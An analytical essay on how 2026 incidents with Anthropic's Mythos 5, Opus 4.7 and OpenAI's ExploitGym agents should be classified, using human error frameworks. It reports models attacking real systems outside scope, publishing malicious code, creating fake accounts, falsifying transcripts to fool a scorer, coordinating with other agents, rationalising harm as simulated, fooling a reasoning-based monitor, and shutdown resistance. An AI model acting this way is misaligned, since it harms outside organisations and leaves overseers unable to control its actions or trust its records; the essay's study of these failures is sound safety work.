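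The July report already contained reasons to doubt the original diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and promised more training on this. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and continued anyway.

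By August 31, Anthropic had identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one: motivated reasoning and recklessness. It had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored the signs that their surroundings were real. Motivated reasoning, which Anthropic renamed "biased reasoning" on September 9, means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. In its September assessment, Anthropic also admitted that it had been wrong to make firm claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. Its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

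### What Mythos 5 knew

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. It treated what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and took no position in 27%.

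The gap probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. The copies also hadn't read a prompt saying that they were offline. Such a prompt would give any reader some reason to expect a simulation.

A misleading prompt can't so easily explain how the model's answers changed during the run. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers were yes. The share then fell to about 15% and was near zero when the model published the package. By then Mythos 5 had seen much more evidence that the internet was real, so an unbiased reader should have become less confident that the environment was simulated.

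Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would read them. When the researchers described a question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In other cases, when the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

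The researchers then used resampling to test whether Mythos 5's stated belief that the systems were simulated had caused its actions. They reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of reruns in which it reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, a rate similar to before. In one rerun, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". If it had acted mainly because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made these actions rarer.

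When the researchers added a line stating that Mythos 5 had reached a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, though, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt about whether the systems were real as permission to continue.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended heavily on how recently the model had read it.

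| Position of the scope reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity influences it more than the instruction does. The incident involved nearly 1,900 actions, so a single statement of scope might not have restrained Mythos 5 for long. But a rule in the original prompt could work better than these reminders, because it would apply before the model did anything wrong.

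All these reruns began partway through a transcript in which the model had already left its intended environment, so some of the misbehavior may just continue what was already in the transcript. Other language models simulated some of the replies and graded the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

Evidence from the model's internal activity is weaker. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. A tool that translates internal activity into text showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of them. The tool's output is sometimes false, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

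### Why Opus 4.7 and the research model look different

In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had recognized that its target was real and continued, while the research model, the newest, had stopped on its own. The later experiments made Opus 4.7 look better and the research model's restraint look less dependable.

When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorized to be there. Its usual explanation was that the organizers had probably arranged for a real company to take part. Resampling supported this account. Evidence about authorization made a large difference, while adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost none, since Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real.

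| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A banner on the site saying access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 was still careless. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorized it to attack a real company's systems, it always conceded that nobody had. On average, it estimated a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which is far too high to justify deleting an account.

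The research model took more care. It used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) considering whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence it gathered to be signs of a real system, while it had judged only 31% that way in its own reasoning, so it too was biased. But when the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it never attacked the targets and looked for simulated ones instead.

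Its decision to stop was also less reliable than it had appeared. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognized the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack might have continued indefinitely.

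Letting the model quit worked much better. The researchers changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, it quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, but its exit command didn't work.

### What independent investigators found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught Mythos 5 misbehaving in its own tests in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain this incident. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer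 to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model attacked. They edited the summary of earlier work that it had relied on during the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and reran the episode in a simulation. With all 16 pieces included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every rerun. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

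These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which one plain statement stopped the original attack. Where the text appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest output the model had read, while AISI's edits were in a summary of past work. Anthropic's reminders also became much less effective within three turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that every clearly invalid argument they identified from Mythos 5 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would sometimes have favored the opposite. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain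 them.

AISI was investigating a failure in its own tests, and it shared its findings with Anthropic while both groups worked. METR is supposed to provide a more independent view of the four Claude incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers interviews with employees, who may share confidential information, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had apparently not published any findings on the incidents by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's August risk report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of AI research.

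### Which kind of failure each model committed

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that a model had tried to hide its actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue any aim beyond its task, which is strong evidence against sabotage.

| Model | What changed its behavior in reruns | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that it lacked authorization | Mistake about permission |
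| Research model | Certainty that the target was real, or a way to quit | Mistake about its surroundings, prolonged by bias |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Probably a mistake, after a fault prevented it from quitting |
| Mythos 5 | An outright statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of scope | Violation, with a doubtful belief as the excuse |

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. It may have made a mistake, since its prompt set no limits on where it could search and it gave up its original route once the facts were beyond doubt. But it had itself written that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, and it went ahead anyway. In reruns, it was about as likely to continue when it acknowledged in its reasoning that the internet might be real as when it did not.

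Applying the culpability guide used in Los Angeles County would mean asking whether Mythos 5 held its belief in good faith. That looks doubtful, because the belief grew firmer as evidence against it accumulated, and it weakened when no operator would read the answer. "Violation" therefore fits better than "mistake", though the evidence does not show that the model knew the systems were real.

Mythos 5's lack of concealment also may not be consistent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's tests, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It was apparently still trying to solve the exercise, so this too may have been a concealed violation, but the four Claude incidents alone would have been more reassuring.

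### How the remedies changed

The remedies Anthropic announced in July mostly suited an operational failure. They included sealing test environments, watching runs more closely, checking vendors' work and telling models which systems were in scope. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models' motives. But isolation doesn't change how a model behaves when it has internet access, as Mythos 5 did at AISI.

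In August Anthropic added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also gave outside testers detailed advice on scope and described its efforts to repair training environments that rewarded cheating. These efforts address the incentive behind a violation.

In its September investigation, Anthropic found that a different monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's investigators had made much the same error in July, when they accepted the model's account of its surroundings.

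Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, since the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it had done. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might catch both kinds of case, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

Anthropic also reconsidered a choice it had made between two versions of Mythos 5 during training. It trained the first on early forms of tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. It trained the second without these tasks and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

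Anthropic now says that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it on a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the saved version averaged about 5.2 before this training and 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from.

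Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked for recent models, and did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model correctly believed its surroundings were simulated and used that to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The harmful step would then be to infer that anything is acceptable in a simulation.

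To check newer models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger improvement across 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

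## What kind of failure was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In the Claude incidents, each model acted alone, and the hardest question was what it believed. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved hundreds of agents acting together, and many of them wrote that they were going beyond their task.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to leave each other messages and get online through it.

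Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

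According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

### Mistakes by OpenAI and by its agents

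The case for calling the incident an error starts with the test itself. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as solved ones. Some unsolved tasks may only have been very hard, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its own task was impossible in this way, and its first message asked for ideas.

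In July, before the detailed reports came out, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there was no "rogue" agent. He wrote that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to break into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Later evidence supports the charge of sloppiness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

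But the agents generally did not think the attack was part of the exercise. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually said it had permission to attack a real company. Outsiders can't check the instructions' exact wording because OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

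The agents did make one large mistake about how OpenAI would score them. They had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. They could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of their further efforts improved their scores.

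Correcting that belief might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would then have cheated successfully. The mistake helps explain why the cheating grew so elaborate, but not why the agents were willing to cheat.

### Why the agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 attackers, all from the hour when the most attackers joined. An attacker could give more than one reason.

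| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

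According to these classifications, about 60 of the 100 agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but most of these agents did not need them.

This fits a violation better than an error. One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. The first excuse, that the task was impossible, is typical of a situational violation, like that of the shunters whose shackles were too short. The second, that its peers were doing it, is typical of a routine violation. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat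 once they had seen it work.

Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on, as had the more serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents. Reinforcement learning would be expected to make rewarded behavior more common, though the increase doesn't prove that the rewards caused it.

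OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the message board as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer. The effect of length is harder to interpret, because longer runs may have given agents more opportunity to find the board without changing their motives. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in 10 hours and a 40% chance in 50, even if it never becomes more willing to break rules.

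The agents' willingness to help each other is the hardest part of the incident to explain as ordinary reward hacking. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment because it had a very large budget left, but others urged it on and it decided, "Sacrifice rational." It had less to lose than this suggests, because it believed it had already seen its flag in a way that would disqualify it. Training to collaborate may also have made agents more willing to take orders from strangers.

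A person who breaks a rule to help colleagues still commits a violation in Reason's scheme, but this kind of violation is harder for a developer to discourage. A monitor that lowers an agent's score only for cheating on its own task won't penalize an agent that helps a hundred others cheat and then fails its own task without cheating. The monitor would also have to penalize helping others cheat.

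A few agents held back. One asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. An agent that had gained the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers avoided doing either, though it kept investigating with stolen credentials. These cases suggest that the agents were not aiming to damage Hugging Face. They also show that some agents could recognize and observe an ethical limit, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

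### Were the agents trying to deceive people?

Falsified records are the strongest evidence for sabotage. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own work, and they shared increasingly sophisticated ways to do it. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These entries were all small, obvious tests. The agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success.

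In the reasoning that investigators saw, the agents aimed this deception at the automated scorer. They discussed the tampering openly in their chains of thought and showed little interest in hiding that reasoning. Someone trying to deceive human investigators would have had good reason to hide both the tampering and the reasoning. Attempts to mislead people were rare and fairly weak. In one, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

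OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. It also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. However, the outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use records other than those transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because a record altered to fool a program can also mislead a person.

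No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead. This is troubling in a system that is supposed to help its operators, but people also behave this way in a workplace where everyone breaks the same rule.

The evidence therefore favors a concealed violation over sabotage, but the investigation's limits matter for this question. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents gained full control of a research computing cluster by July 19. OpenAI describes that attack in some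 detail but says much less about the agents' reasons, so the finding that they were mostly trying to fool a scorer may not apply to it.

The investigators also had limited access. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

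Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so AI agents did much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One didn't make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious, and another suggested that the first had made the change sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved it. The search for false entries also missed at least one known case. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts had lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Because of these weaknesses, the investigation is more likely to have understated deception than to have reported deception that didn't happen.

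### How OpenAI's diagnosis changed

OpenAI had several chances to classify the behavior before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On June 27, an automated alert led staff to the security test, where they found agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

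On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company closed the route they had used, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board.

OpenAI had treated a violation as a technical fault. The repair was necessary, but it left the agents with the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood even the attack on Hugging Face primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic revised its view of the Claude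 incidents in the same direction.

OpenAI's plan has four parts, which answer different diagnoses.

| Part of the plan | Main measures | Diagnosis it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Secured infrastructure | Stronger isolation, several independent barriers, regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weaknesses | Sabotage, though it limits damage from any cause |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Automated review of agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing | Violation, and sabotage if the agents reveal their plans |
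| Alignment training | Rewards that discourage unsafe conduct, training in honesty, resistance to instructions from unverified agents | Violation |
| Incident response | Agreed triggers for raising an alarm, clear authority to stop work | Errors by OpenAI's staff |

The infrastructure changes are adversarial controls. OpenAI now assumes that an agent may take over any one part of its research systems, and designs them so that other barriers would then contain it.

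Monitoring would probably have helped in July, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring would help less against agents that had learned not to reveal what they were doing. The June alert shows that detection isn't enough if the people who receive the warning think the behavior is harmless. New rules on how quickly staff must respond and who can halt a test address that weakness.

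Of the four parts, alignment training most directly addresses why the agents broke the rules. None of the four is mainly about impossible tasks, but OpenAI plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. There is some reason to expect this to help, because in Anthropic's reruns the research model always quit soon after losing its target if its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty.

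### The test with production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would attack systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's research tests normally use short, generic instructions. Switching to the instructions and tools from Codex, its coding product, could reduce the rate of these attacks to less than 1% of the original. The Codex instructions encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

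This large effect suggests that whether the models pursued an attack depended on the circumstances. It is also good news for customers, who use the models with these instructions and further safeguards. In another preliminary experiment, an automated reviewer that checks risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

The result is much weaker evidence of why the models had misbehaved. As in the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions could stop both an agent that had misunderstood its limits and one that had knowingly crossed them. A saboteur might also behave well if the production set-up led it to expect closer supervision. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the tools together, the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

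"Less than 1%" is also relative to the original rate, which OpenAI does not give. If the original rate was 50%, the new one could be almost 0.5%, or nearly 50 attacks in 10,000 runs. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July, and just one of them founded the message board that the others joined. A low rate for agents tested separately therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for a group that can share what it finds. OpenAI describes the result as preliminary and says that the rate "can" fall this far, so other models or tasks may show a smaller drop.

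The finding also does not remove the danger from research. OpenAI turned safeguards off in July to learn what its models could do without them. Adding the production instructions to such tests might make them safer but could also hide some of the abilities they are meant to measure.

### Is this an ordinary engineering problem?

Early commentators disagreed more about how alarming the incident was than about what the agents had done. In July, Fortune (2026) cited experts who said it was far from the worst misbehavior that safety researchers fear. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, said OpenAI had not released the information needed to tell whether the AI knew it was doing wrong. The transcripts have since shown that many agents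 at least recognized that they were exceeding their authority.

OpenAI's descriptions of the incident vary in tone. In its summary, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In the technical report, it describes an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

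That combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI trains models to persist because persistence is useful, and it admits that it can't ensure every training task is solvable. The third condition followed largely from the other two, since agents that would not give up on tasks they could not solve looked for help. Developers also increasingly want agents to work in teams. Better isolation would make another message board harder to build, but the conditions that led to this one are likely to recur.

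Mowshowitz made a broader criticism in August, before OpenAI published its full account. He welcomed the company's willingness to pause some development and spend heavily on safeguards, but objected that it "continues to view this as a practical engineering problem". He doubted that it could meet the challenges ahead with that approach, even if its ordinary engineering improved radically.

If the incident was a violation caused by bad tasks and badly chosen rewards, much of the remedy is practical engineering. Developers can repair tasks, reward honest failure and penalize cheating, as they would for other reward hacking. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger if training has made the agents generally ready to override known limits that block a goal. If one opportunity were removed, they would then look for another, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt its package service. But that repair changed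 only what the agents could reach, while the new plan is also meant to change what they learn to do. The test of the plan will be whether models trained this way respect limits in situations their training did not cover.

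## Do categories made for people fit AI systems?

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their diagnoses of the 2026 incidents, although what the agents had done was the same. Critics of error classification have long argued that a category can reflect the investigator as much as the act. Applying Reason's scheme to AI systems raises another doubt, because the scheme starts from what a person intended, and a model may not intend anything in that sense.

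### Where investigators stop looking

Every cause of an accident has causes of its own, so an investigation could continue indefinitely. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a "stop rule" by which investigators tend to trace causes backward until they reach one that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and that they know how to fix. The remedies they already know can therefore influence which cause they identify.

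Suppose three teams at an AI company investigate why an agent deleted a database. The team that writes instructions finds an ambiguous prompt, the training team finds that the agent was rewarded for passing tests by any means, and the security team finds that it had more access than it needed. All three may be right, but each has stopped at the cause it can repair. In *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel suggests a psychological reason for stopping early, quoting Nietzsche's remark that a familiar cause brings relief, so that "any explanation is better than none".

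The same mistake is easy to make with artificial tests. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that test designers can easily overlook conflicting instructions and accidental nudges, and that investigations then often uncover those flaws instead of the model's motives.

The shutdown experiments show that researchers' conclusions can depend heavily on when they stop testing. Google DeepMind found wording that made three models comply, and interpreted the original resistance as a sign of "accident risk" more than of models pursuing their own agenda. A commenter objected that developers can block each unwanted act with another instruction without changing the reasoning behind it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) later reported more than 100,000 trials with 13 models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered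 with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind's wording might have stopped some of these models too, but its success with three models can't show why the others interfered.

Investigators have to stop searching for causes somewhere, and if the aim is prevention, a cause they can fix is a sensible place. The danger is that they stop at the first one they find. AI developers can guard against this better than most accident investigators, because they can apply the fix, rerun the task and see whether the agent fails in another way.

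### Whether raters agree

If a category depended mainly on the investigator, trained people would often classify the same act differently. Researchers have tested whether they do with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed from Reason's work. Its 19 categories cover unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the wider organization.

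Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people with similar training to sort 95 causes from real accident reports. Overall agreement was acceptable, but it fell below the minimum standard in five categories. Two of these were skill-based errors and decision errors, which correspond roughly to slips and mistakes, so raters had trouble with the distinction that Reason's scheme starts from. Agreement was also below the standard for violations by supervisors, but not for violations by front-line workers.

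Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded in a journal article from the same project that HFACS was reliable. Wiegmann and Shappell co-wrote the article, and the task was easier than a real investigation because the researchers had already identified the causes and the raters only had to label them.

Earlier results are disputed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that only six of the 14 had specifically examined agreement between raters, and that five of those six found the system unreliable.

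Three of the six tests used a military version with about 150 detailed codes. Burnham points out that overall agreement looked good mainly because raters agreed on which codes clearly did not apply. For example, if two raters each choose three of 150 codes and have none in common, they still agree on the other 144, or 96%. Shappell answered that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS. That is a fair defense of the original system, but it leaves only three direct tests. Two of them were unfavorable, and the third had just two raters.

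These studies support using a few broad categories rather than many narrow ones. An AI developer can probably separate errors from violations more consistently than slips from mistakes, although nobody has tested this on AI incidents with a comparable number of raters. Using AI models as raters doesn't remove this inconsistency. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

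### Causes outside the agent

Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to the label "human error" even when people apply it consistently. Dekker sees the label as something to explain rather than an explanation, and thinks prevention should start with the conditions in which people work. Hollnagel once wrote that "there is no such thing as human error". Rasmussen likewise judged that large programs to define and sort human behavior as errors had achieved no significant success.

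*Human error and models of behaviour* (Massaiu, 2006) argues that calling an act an error means comparing it with a standard of correct performance. An operator who opens a valve makes the same movement whether or not the valve should have stayed closed. Massaiu would keep the term "error", provided investigators state their standard. For an AI agent, the standard is the specification. If the specification didn't cover the situation, investigators may add the missing requirement afterward and then blame the agent for not meeting it.

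Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan designed their framework for AI incidents to look beyond the agent's last act. It traces system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information; and the agent's own cognitive errors. Applied to the deleted database, it might produce the following:

| Factor | Possible contribution to the deletion | Records that could reveal it |
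|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded any route to a passing test | Training methods, log of changes to the model, developer's standing instructions |
| Contextual | The test database's address led to the live one, and the agent had permission to delete it | User's prompt, files the agent read, tool permissions and error messages |
| Cognitive | The agent overlooked the word "live" | Model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

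All three rows can apply to one deletion, so a single label would leave out two of them. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete, timestamped activity logs, system documentation, and details of each tool's state before, during and after the incident. To rerun an incident, investigators also need access to the exact model version and its settings. These records contain private information, so developers delete many of them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and under agreements with some customers it normally stored nothing.

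The agent's part in a failure still matters when we look at the whole system. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The assistant may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Better filtering would help in both cases, but in the second it would leave the assistant willing to obey instructions it recognized as malicious, so the developer needs to know which happened.

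### Whether there is an intention to classify

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) questions whether researchers have good evidence that models scheme at all. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it only repeated a request for an orange.

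Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers who study scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often work without control conditions or a clear theory, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a test meant to block bots and lied to him about being an AI, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which could have been bad moves.

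Another question is whether an alarming story makes ordinary behavior look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver between them without worrying anyone. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down faces a similar conflict. We can tell whether a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out is cheating only by seeing whether it keeps happening.

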